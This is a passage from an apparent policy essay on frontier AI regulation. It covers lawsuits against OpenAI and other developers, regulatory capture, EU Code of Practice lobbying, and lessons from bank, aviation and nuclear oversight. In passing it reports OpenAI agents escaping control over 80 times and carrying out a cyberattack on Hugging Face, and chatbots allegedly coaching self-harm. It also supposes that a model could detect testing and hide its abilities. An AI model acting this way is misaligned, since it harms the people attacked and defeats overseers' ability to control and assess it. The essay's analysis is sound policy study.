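The most important difference is probably what a court can order. SB 53 provides only for a fine, but California wants a judge to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

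The size of the fines under the Unfair Competition Law depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it found that OpenAI had deceived a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. California wouldn't necessarily get anything close to that, but the older law allows a larger penalty than it first appears to.

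Suing under the older laws also avoids the problem of interpreting OpenAI's framework. To show that OpenAI misled people, the state can use any of the company's public statements, including promises in documents that the company never meant to be legally binding. That makes it harder for a developer to escape liability by keeping its demanding promises in a voluntary policy and writing a less demanding one for SB 53. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on promises, so it could succeed even against a developer that had made none.

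Before SB 53 existed, California Attorney General Bonta had argued that general law covered AI. In January 2025, he advised companies that existing state laws applied to both the development and the use of AI, in guidance announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Legal Advisories on the Application of California Law*. He made the same point after suing OpenAI, saying, "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple". Companies, he said, must not build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards.

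Nobody can rewrite a rule this general to suit one company, and it covers dangers that the company never thought to list. But developers have little idea what counts as a proper safeguard until a court decides, probably years later. A framework, by contrast, can specify in advance how many days of testing engineers must do.

Nuisance suits against large industries have also had mixed results. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it thought judges should not use nuisance law to set policy for an industry. OpenAI could make a similar argument in California, but it would have to explain why a cyberattack by its own agents is a matter of industry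 policy.

Lawsuits based on companies' public statements could also discourage companies from making them. If OpenAI had never published assurances about its monitoring, Bonta would have less evidence of deception. OpenAI's lawyers may now advise it to publish fewer. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring developers to publish some information about their safety practices, so the older laws probably work better alongside it than they would alone.

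### A lawsuit against five developers

A few days before California sued OpenAI, four non-profit groups brought a much more ambitious case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court to stop them from developing more advanced models. The groups could not have sued under SB 53, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies, as its title indicates, on the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta also used. The groups argue that the companies' business practices create a public nuisance and are therefore unfair competition, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

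The groups base their opening argument on what the companies and their leaders have said about the danger, rather than on broken safety frameworks. They quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cite a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Finally, they cite a document Anthropic filed for investors that same week, which warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

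These statements make it hard for the companies to claim the danger is imaginary, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular model. Amodei's 25% is a guess about the future of AI as a whole, not an estimate of the harm from Anthropic's next release. Someone could believe it and still think careful companies should stay at the frontier. The groups also point to actual break-ins by AI agents, which are better evidence of present harm but don't by themselves show that stopping is the only remedy.

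Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, a requirement that has applied to private plaintiffs since 2004. A non-profit may be able to show that it spent money responding to the problem, but one organisation would find it difficult to prove its own loss from a risk that everyone shares equally.

Other states have used general law too. In June, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive practices and under common law, which judges develop case by case. The suit was mainly about harm to ChatGPT users, but in September Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to hurt themselves or others. They also want a court to stop the company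 from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

Some of these requests would require a judge to make a very large decision. To order OpenAI to monitor its agents, a judge needs to understand what went wrong in July, with help from expert witnesses. But stopping five companies from developing better models would require the judge to decide, for everyone who might use those models or be hurt by them, whether the benefits are worth the danger. SB 53 left much of that decision to the companies. A court would at least be independent of them, but the public would have no vote on its decision unless the legislature later changed the law.

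## What does reliance on developers' expertise do to a regulator's legitimacy?

Courts, agencies and legislatures that take decisions about AI away from the companies usually still have to learn about the models from those companies. Even California, which is suing OpenAI, relies on OpenAI's own count for its claim that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

A regulator can depend on developers for information, staff, tests, concepts and drafting. The table shows what each form of dependence puts at risk, using the three sources of legitimacy that Scharpf and Schmidt distinguished: input (people's participation), throughput (an open and competent process) and output (good results).

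| What developers supply | Example | Legitimacy most at risk | When it does little harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Reports of incidents | Output, because a company can leave out what hurts it | The law says what to report, and officials can inspect the originals |
| **Staff** | An agency hires a developer's engineer | Throughput, because the engineer may favour old colleagues | The engineer stays out of cases about the former employer |
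| **Tests** | An agency accepts a company's finding that its model can't help make a weapon | Output, because the finding may be wrong | Somebody else can repeat the test or run a different one |
| **Concepts** | A law adopts the companies' way of describing the danger | Input, because the description settles which harms count | Legislators have heard from people who would describe it differently |
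| **Drafting** | A company writes a bill, as Anthropic did | Input and throughput, because others may see the text too late | Everyone knows who wrote it, and officials can change it |

Depending on developers for information is the most ordinary of these. Tax offices rely on people to declare their own income, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the offices illegitimate, because they can demand receipts.

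Borrowed concepts are harder to notice. SB 53 and the companies' frameworks both concentrate on single disasters caused by very capable models. Suppose a chatbot gives slightly bad medical advice to 10 million people, and one in every 100,000 of them dies as a result. Those 100 deaths are twice the number in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but they don't count because they didn't happen in a single incident. Excluding them may be sensible, since other laws deal with bad medical advice, but people who disagree need a chance to object while legislators are still choosing the definition.

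When a regulator adopts text that a company drafted, the company can get something the public would probably have refused. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, report that Microsoft and a lobby group, DigitalEurope, secured a clause that keeps the public from seeing information about the environmental impact of individual data centres. Legal experts told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause might break EU transparency rules.

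### What counts as capture?

Critics often call this reliance regulatory capture, but capture is a more specific charge. The classic account, the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argues that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its products or fix its prices, and the industry can offer politicians votes and money in return.

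Stigler thought industries usually win fights over regulation because each company has more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule would bring five companies $12 million a year each and cost 30 million customers $2 each. The total gain and the total loss are both $60 million. Each company can afford a lobbyist, but fighting the rule to save $2 isn't worth a customer's time.

In AI, this theory suggests that the largest developers will ask for rules, such as licensing requirements, that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) casts doubt on this, arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It gives more weight to the risk that lawyers, hospitals, universities and others whose work AI threatens would pressure a central AI regulator to protect them. It treats this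 as a reason not to create such a regulator, though the same groups can also lobby a legislature.

Stigler's theory makes capture easy to allege, because most rules benefit some company. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a much stricter test. They define capture as an industry repeatedly and deliberately steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A critic therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry sought this shift and plausibly caused it.

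Suppose an agency cuts a compulsory testing period from thirty days to twenty after a developer asks it to. The cut looks suspicious, but the public may have lost nothing if testers had never found anything after day twenty, and the developer may not have caused the cut if the agency's staff had recommended it before the request.

Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still helps people but less than it should. Opponents of regulation often find evidence of weak capture and recommend abolition, which would make sense only if the capture were strong.

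Two other theories explain how a regulator could go wrong without taking favours. One is information capture, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may overturn the rule if they ignore an important one. Companies can therefore send in far more technical detail than anybody can digest. Small public-interest groups can't keep up and drop out, which leaves officials discussing the rule mainly with the industry.

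James Kwak, another legal scholar, argued in Carpenter and Moss's book that bank regulators are more willing to accept a view from people they identify with, look up to or know socially. He called this cultural capture. An AI official who trained beside a company's engineers might likewise give their arguments more weight than they deserve. Such capture is very hard to prove by Carpenter and Moss's test, since the engineers may not be trying to influence anyone.

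*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely when technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions hold for frontier AI, but this shows only that capture is a serious risk.

### How AI companies influence policy

Most lobbying happens in private, so researchers have to ask people who have seen it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people in American government, universities and think tanks. None worked at the time for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

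Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider) in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and "information management", mainly withholding important facts, in nine. Seven mentioned the status of technology executives and engineers, which is one part of Kwak's theory. Only one mentioned the flood of information that worried Wagner. AI companies seem to gain more from withholding information than from supplying too much of it.

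Interviewees worried that voluntary safety frameworks such as Anthropic's would in effect set the agenda for regulation, and SB 53 later required frameworks of roughly that kind. Wei and colleagues add that such influence need not be harmful. One former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to adopt their existing practices, because complying would cost them little and their competitors would have to follow the same practices. The staffer also said that companies like to argue about technical details, where officials are bound to lose because the companies produce most of the data.

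Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, which is nearly the opposite of Stigler's prediction. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hurt competitors, and one of those three thought legal barriers hardly mattered when training a model already cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured.

The numbers reflect what a small group of informed outsiders noticed, after reading a list that may have prompted some of their answers. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and no lobbyist for a developer had the chance to disagree. The interviews also took place before any of the frontier AI laws had taken effect, so they offer almost no evidence of how companies deal with the officials who enforce them.

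More recent counts of lobbying point in the same direction but have their own problems. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 patterns of capture in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 examples. One of the most common patterns was the argument that regulation stifles innovation or is just red tape. A company that makes this argument is trying to influence policy, but that isn't capture unless the policy gets worse as a result.

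The companies have a lot of money to spend on influencing regulation. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, though not all of it went on AI. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. One of their interviewees expected political donations to become more important, and they have. Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates who favour light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. AI companies don't all want the same laws, but they all have more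 influence than voters who can't spend millions on an election.

Formal consultations may be less one-sided. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on AI that people and organisations had sent to US agencies, and used a language model to identify every source cited. For comments of the same length, universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses did.

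Tran and colleagues conclude that these comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture, which seems a little too strong. Wagner was worried about sheer volume, which they set aside by comparing comments of equal length and leaving out attached reports. They also counted citations, but a company's most valuable evidence may be unpublished data that nobody else could cite. Their results make it hard to argue that officials have to depend on companies for published research. When businesses cited their own work, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

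### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is the best-documented case of developers helping to write the rules for frontier AI. Work began on September 30, 2024, with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote three drafts, took comments on each, and published the final version on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline.

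The European Commission invited developers, as the "main addressees of the Code", to separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend. The Commission promised to share the minutes with all participants, but they never arrived, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. In the larger meetings, these organisations had to submit questions in advance through an app, where others voted on them, and could not unmute themselves to speak. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

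A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that everyone could take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own invitation to the developers. A better defence is that the developers would have to carry out the Code and knew most about whether they could. Google complained, correctly, that the other participants heavily outnumbered developers, but a seat in a small workshop gives more influence than one in a meeting of hundreds. Near the end of the process, a few leading American companies also had private meetings and were the only ones to see the latest text, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.

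The consultants who helped the Commission run the process had ties to the industry too. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in 2024 after agreeing to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reports that campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that this was a conflict of interest. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, but did not describe them as writing the Code. Summarising still gives consultants some influence, because the drafters may never read the original comments.

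The text changed in ways that the companies wanted. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every developer of the most advanced models had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for this to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. Developers would have had to carry out "copyright due diligence" on third-party data, but the third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The third draft also had no key performance indicators, measurable targets that would have made the commitments easier to check. The drafters said they had sharpened the reporting requirements instead.

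Companies did not get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign the final code. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the final version still left fundamental rights off the list of risks that developers must always assess, but it required them to look for other risks that could be systemic. Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament who negotiated the AI Act, said that the final text had gained important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that developers had "obtained important concessions" (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

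By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence suggests capture but doesn't prove it. The identical wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft tried to get the rule on discrimination changed, and the rule did change as they asked. It is less clear what the public interest required. The drafters argued that a developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the company that uses it to sort job applications, for example, should be responsible for discrimination. That position is reasonable even though it suits Google. It is also unclear whether the lobbying caused the change, since the drafters may have found the argument persuasive, and the US government was also pressing the EU to loosen the Code.

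The Commission's critics have a stronger case about the process, and they don't need to prove capture to make it. If the minutes had circulated, a campaign group could have read Google's argument about discrimination and answered it before the third draft. The Commission had promised to circulate them but apparently didn't.

The companies also had power unrelated to their expertise, because the Code was voluntary and a Code that nobody signed would have been embarrassing. One civil-society participant thought the drafters were trying to give developers just enough to get their signatures. The AI Act limited this power somewhat, because it also binds companies that don't sign. Even so, a regulator that needs the companies' agreement is bargaining with them, and may describe a concession as technical advice.

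### Changing employers

Few people understand frontier AI without having worked for a developer, received money from one or wanted a job at one. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much this "revolving door" mattered, but several expected it to matter more once governments had rules to enforce. They cited Cédric O, a former French minister who helped found the developer Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company.

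The Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, by Ziosi and her co-authors, illustrates how small this field is. Its author notes list where people went after working on it. Besides the moves to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, two of the writers joined Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Another writer, Kevin Wei, led the interview study on capture.

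The notes don't show that the people who later joined AI companies had gone easy on them in the hope of a job. The guide argues that California should strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, which a company would have little reason to reward. The notes also list who moved where, so readers can look for bias themselves. Critics of weak regulators ask for moves like the one to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and needs somebody who understands them.

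A government can limit the danger of people moving between regulators and companies without banning such moves. In 2024, a manager who had spent over 20 years in the European Commission's competition department joined a multinational company to handle competition matters. The Commission restricted the manager's new work because of links to cases the manager had been responsible for. The European Ombudsman examined the case, approved of this approach and found no maladministration. A similar rule could keep a former OpenAI engineer at an AI agency away from OpenAI's cases. It would be harder to apply in an agency with only three people who can read a safety report, because all three might have worked for the same company.

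Moves into government raise the same question. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) reports in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* that the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2026 into the Commission's appointment of businessman Jim Hagemann Snabe as its AI envoy. Campaigners had objected to his business roles, including chairing a supervisory board, but opening an inquiry does not mean the Ombudsman has found against him.

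### Judging an expert with a stake in the answer

Suppose a developer tells an agency that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. The officials who must decide whether to believe this may not understand the tests behind the claim. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up a similar problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asking how a layperson could reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualifications each has, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

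Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add no evidence for what the guru says if they would repeat whatever the guru said. The same is true of an outside laboratory that reruns the developer's tests and accepts the developer's interpretation of the results.

Suppose the officials start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model has the dangerous ability. If it doesn't, the developer will certainly say so. The report's value as evidence depends on how likely the developer would be to say the same about a model that had the ability.

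| Who says the model is safe | How often they would say so about a dangerous model | Chance that it is dangerous after all |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | n/a | 20% |
| A very reliable developer | 10% of the time | 2% |
| A less reliable developer | 50% of the time | 11% |
| A developer that always says so | 100% of the time | 20% |
| The less reliable developer and a laboratory that copies it | 50% of the time | 11% |
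| The less reliable developer and an equally reliable, fully independent laboratory | 25% of the time | 6% |

Full independence is hard to achieve. If a model can detect that it is being tested and hide its abilities, both the developer and the laboratory may misjudge what it can do, even if they have had no contact with each other.

A developer's denial that its model has dangerous capabilities is less reliable because the developer wants to sell the model, but it is still some evidence. Karnofsky's remark about the "pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" gives officials good reason to worry about the 50% figure. An admission deserves more trust because it can work against the company, as when OpenAI made Astra harder to release by announcing that it had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Even so, a company might gain from frightening claims if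 customers took them as a sign of quality.

Track records are useful because novices can sometimes check them. In Goldman's example, someone who knows no astronomy can't follow the prediction of an eclipse but can look at the sky on the day. Similarly, an agency could keep a list of every dangerous ability that a developer has said its models lacked, and note when somebody later found one. Such a list would take years to mean much. A company that was wrong one time in ten would still have a 12% chance of a clean record after twenty denials, and a false denial would not show up if nobody had looked for the ability.

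The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that anyone with a basic education and internet access could work out whom to believe about climate change. She proposed that they check whether someone is an expert in the right subject, is honest, and behaves responsibly towards other researchers. Conflicts of interest and a history of misleading people count against an expert's honesty. Avoiding peer review, or repeating a claim without answering its critics, is irresponsible. People should then check whether the experts who pass these tests agree.

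Relying on experts is easier to justify in climate science than in AI. Thousands of scientists can examine the same temperature records, and nearly all agree that humans are warming the planet. But only people given access by the developer can study an unreleased model, so there may be no wider community of experts to agree or disagree. Officials also cannot ignore everyone with a conflict of interest, because that might leave nobody who has seen the model.

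Officials can still use Anderson's questions about conduct to assess claims such as OpenAI's disputed one in February that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI's admission that it couldn't measure this definitively is a sign of honesty, but the experts it cited were its own, and their view spared it some extra safeguards. An official who knew nothing about testing could have asked OpenAI to answer the Midas Project's objection and to let an outsider try a different test. If OpenAI had refused, the official would have had a reason to doubt the claim, even without being able to say what was wrong with it.

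Officials can use these methods to judge how far to trust a factual claim, but not to decide whether a 6% chance that the model is dangerous is low enough to release it. The developer has no special expertise on that question for officials to defer to.

### The cost of keeping companies out

A regulator that refused to listen to developers would avoid most of these problems, but it would write worse rules. An engineer at any developer could have caught the mistake in the hypothetical rule that kept model weights off the internet. Peter's argument that an authority loses legitimacy when it ignores reliable expertise applies even if the expert works for the industry. Wei and colleagues also think some industry participation is inevitable and desirable.

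In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) would leave much of AI governance to voluntary standards that companies, researchers and civil-society groups write together. They accept that the people who know most about a technology often have interests that differ from the public's. But the people best placed to speak for the public usually lack the technical knowledge to write workable rules, so every real arrangement involves some compromise between expertise and representing the public. They argue that critics should compare private standards with the regulators governments actually have, not with a perfectly informed and impartial one.

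Relying on industry experts raises questions about the legitimacy of private bodies as well as government regulators. According to Stieffatre, in *European Ombudsman questions Commission's lack of transparency*, the organisations that write the AI Act's technical standards may keep private both who works for them and what they discuss with the Commission. A government agency that relied on the same experts would at least have to answer to elected politicians.

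The need for expertise also justifies some kinds of reliance more than others. Only OpenAI could have told California what the company's agents did inside its own systems, so the state would have known less if it had refused to ask. But many people outside Google and Microsoft could have advised the EU on whether discrimination belonged in the Code, including lawyers who handle discrimination cases and people an automated system had rejected for a job. The drafters could have listened to them as well without losing any of the companies' knowledge, though this would have taken more time and the drafters were already late.

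## What happened when other industries' own plans and models became the rule?

Governments relied on companies' expertise to regulate other industries long before frontier AI existed, and researchers and investigators have examined some of the results. Large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need. Boeing employees check Boeing aircraft on behalf of the US government. Fourteen American states required factories to plan how to pollute less, and the owners of American nuclear plants inspect one another's plants. In each of these arrangements a company does part of the regulator's job, though none is quite like SB 53.

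### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose. If borrowers don't repay, the losses use up this capital before reaching depositors or taxpayers. Banks tend to want less capital than is good for everyone else, partly because they expect governments to rescue them, so regulators set a minimum.

The 1988 international agreement now called Basel I treated nearly all loans to companies alike. A bank needed as much capital to lend to a solid company as to a shaky one, and the shaky one paid more interest. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, was meant to fix this. It let a bank estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year, and the regulators' formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement.

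The table applies the formula to a €100 million loan that lasts two and a half years, assuming the bank loses 45% of the money if the company defaults. It leaves out a 6% surcharge in Basel II. The risk weight is the share of the loan that counts, and the bank needs capital worth 8% of that share.

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required under Basel II | Capital required with the later floor |
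|---|---|---|---|
| None (the fixed rule) | 100% | €8.0m | €8.0m |
| 1% | 92% | €7.4m | €7.4m |
| 0.5% | 70% | €5.6m | €5.8m |
| 0.25% | 49% | €4.0m | €5.8m |

If a loan's true chance of default is 1% but the bank reports 0.5%, the bank needs about a quarter less capital for the same risk.

German supervisors examined each model before a bank could use it to set its capital requirements, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. It then had to check the model against actual defaults every year. This arrangement resembles Braithwaite's plan, in which each company writes its own rules and an agency approves them, so it is a fair test of whether approval is enough.

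Because the supervisors couldn't examine every model at once, many banks spent several years with some loans under their own models and others still under the fixed rule. The banks estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for loans under the models affected their capital requirements. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap to study the 45 German banks that had adopted the new approach.

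For loans under the models, the banks' estimated default rate averaged 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of borrowers defaulted each year from 2008 to 2012. For loans still under the fixed rule, the estimated rate averaged 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% of borrowers defaulted. The estimates were too low only where a low estimate saved the bank money. At the actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the loans under the models, 76% more than they had to hold.

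The recession of those years doesn't explain the gap, since it would have made both sets of estimates less accurate. Differences between the kinds of company the banks moved to the new approach probably don't explain it either. When two banks lent to the same company in the same year, and only one had the loan under its model, that bank's estimate was 22% to 29% lower. The banks also charged more interest on average for loans under the models, which suggests they knew these loans were risky.

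Behn and colleagues don't accuse anyone of fraud. Banks did not lower their risk estimate for an existing loan when it moved to the new approach. The bias was worst in loans made after the reform, and Behn and colleagues compare it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a loan officer may know something discouraging about a borrower that isn't in the accounts, and have less reason to record it when doing so raises the bank's capital requirement. A supervisor who inspected the model's equations would find nothing wrong with them.

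American data support the same conclusion. When several banks share a large loan, regulators collect each bank's estimate of the same borrower's risk. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared fifteen very large banks' estimates for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. The gap between the estimates of a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach a percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted size of a typical loan by a third.

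Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when they looked at changes within each bank, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because banks with little capital are more optimistic. The link was also stronger for loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders know less. One weakness of the sample is that some of the banks were still in a trial period in which their models didn't yet determine their capital requirements, so they had less to gain at the time from a low estimate.

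Regulators kept the models but limited what banks could gain from them. In 2017 the Basel Committee, the international group of bank supervisors, completed a reform that stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. The EU is phasing this in until 2030. The last column of the table shows the effect on a bank whose loans all resemble the one in the example. Such a bank still gains by cutting its estimate from 1% to 0.5%, but not by cutting it from 0.5% to 0.25%.

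The floor works even if supervisors can't tell an honest estimate from a biased one. But it also makes a bank whose borrowers really are very safe hold more capital than their risk justifies.

### Boeing employees who worked for the government

No airline can put a new type of aircraft into service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so the law lets it authorise some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work. Manufacturers such as Boeing pay these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA while they check a design.

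Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor and, with the FAA's approval, had removed mention of it from the pilots' manual.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes four occasions when Boeing's authorised representatives failed to represent the FAA.

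In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training, and an authorised representative agreed. In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but didn't pass them on to the FAA. Another knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a warning that didn't work, and didn't tell the agency.

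Some of this silence was legal. Boeing had no duty to share the ten-second result, much as OpenAI reportedly had no duty under SB 53 to tell California about the attack on Hugging Face. Fear may also explain some of it. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but its engineers didn't always have the information they needed. Those who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual didn't know that Boeing had just made it more powerful. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own experts on several design questions, including lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. The committee's staff call this regulatory capture.

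The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The emails and test records are strong evidence of what Boeing's representatives knew, but it is less clear what would have happened if they had spoken up, because the FAA might have accepted Boeing's reassurances. Delegation doesn't always end this way. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades, and American flying had become much safer.

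In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each person a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and the manufacturer's managers may not interfere with that person's work. Manufacturers also have to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates the review of a critical new design feature, it has to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

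The FAA also took back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX in 2019. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, apparently because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted the bolts. Nobody died, and this was a manufacturing error rather than a flaw in the certified design. A month later, a group of experts set up under the 2020 law reported that Boeing's representatives still had reason to fear retaliation. The FAA let Boeing resume some of the final inspections in September 2025.

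### Factories that had to write a plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made factories study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. Massachusetts, for instance, required factories to write a plan but not to carry it out. These management-based rules resemble SB 53 in letting the company decide what its plan contains.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tested whether state planning laws reduced pollution from manufacturing plants. According to a summary by the EPA, the federal environmental agency, the study followed just over 31,000 plants over time. Those in states with planning laws had a larger fall in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Reviews of the research usually report that the extra fall was about 30% and faded after roughly six years.

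That is impressive for a law that may not require a factory to follow its plan. A likely reason is that waste costs money. The factory has paid for any solvent that evaporates, so an engineer who has to look for waste will sometimes find a saving that nobody had noticed. Factories make the best savings first, which would also explain why the effect faded.

The study has some weaknesses. States chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have put other pressure on polluters at the same time. A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so a fall in total weight doesn't guarantee an equal fall in harm.

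The figures also came from the factories themselves, through a federal register called the Toxics Release Inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of these planning laws, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Reporting thresholds can also distort the figures, because a factory that uses 10,100 pounds of a chemical in a year may have to report its releases while one that uses 9,900 does not. A small cut in use can therefore remove a factory's pollution from the register.

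### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators recovered in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there hadn't heard about the earlier incident. They misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted.

The industry responded within months by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every company operating an American nuclear plant has joined. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watches people work and rates the plant from 1 to 5. INPO also circulates accounts of mishaps, so that operators learn about problems at other plants, such as a stuck valve. It doesn't publish the ratings, but the companies' chief executives hear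 them in front of their peers, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium.

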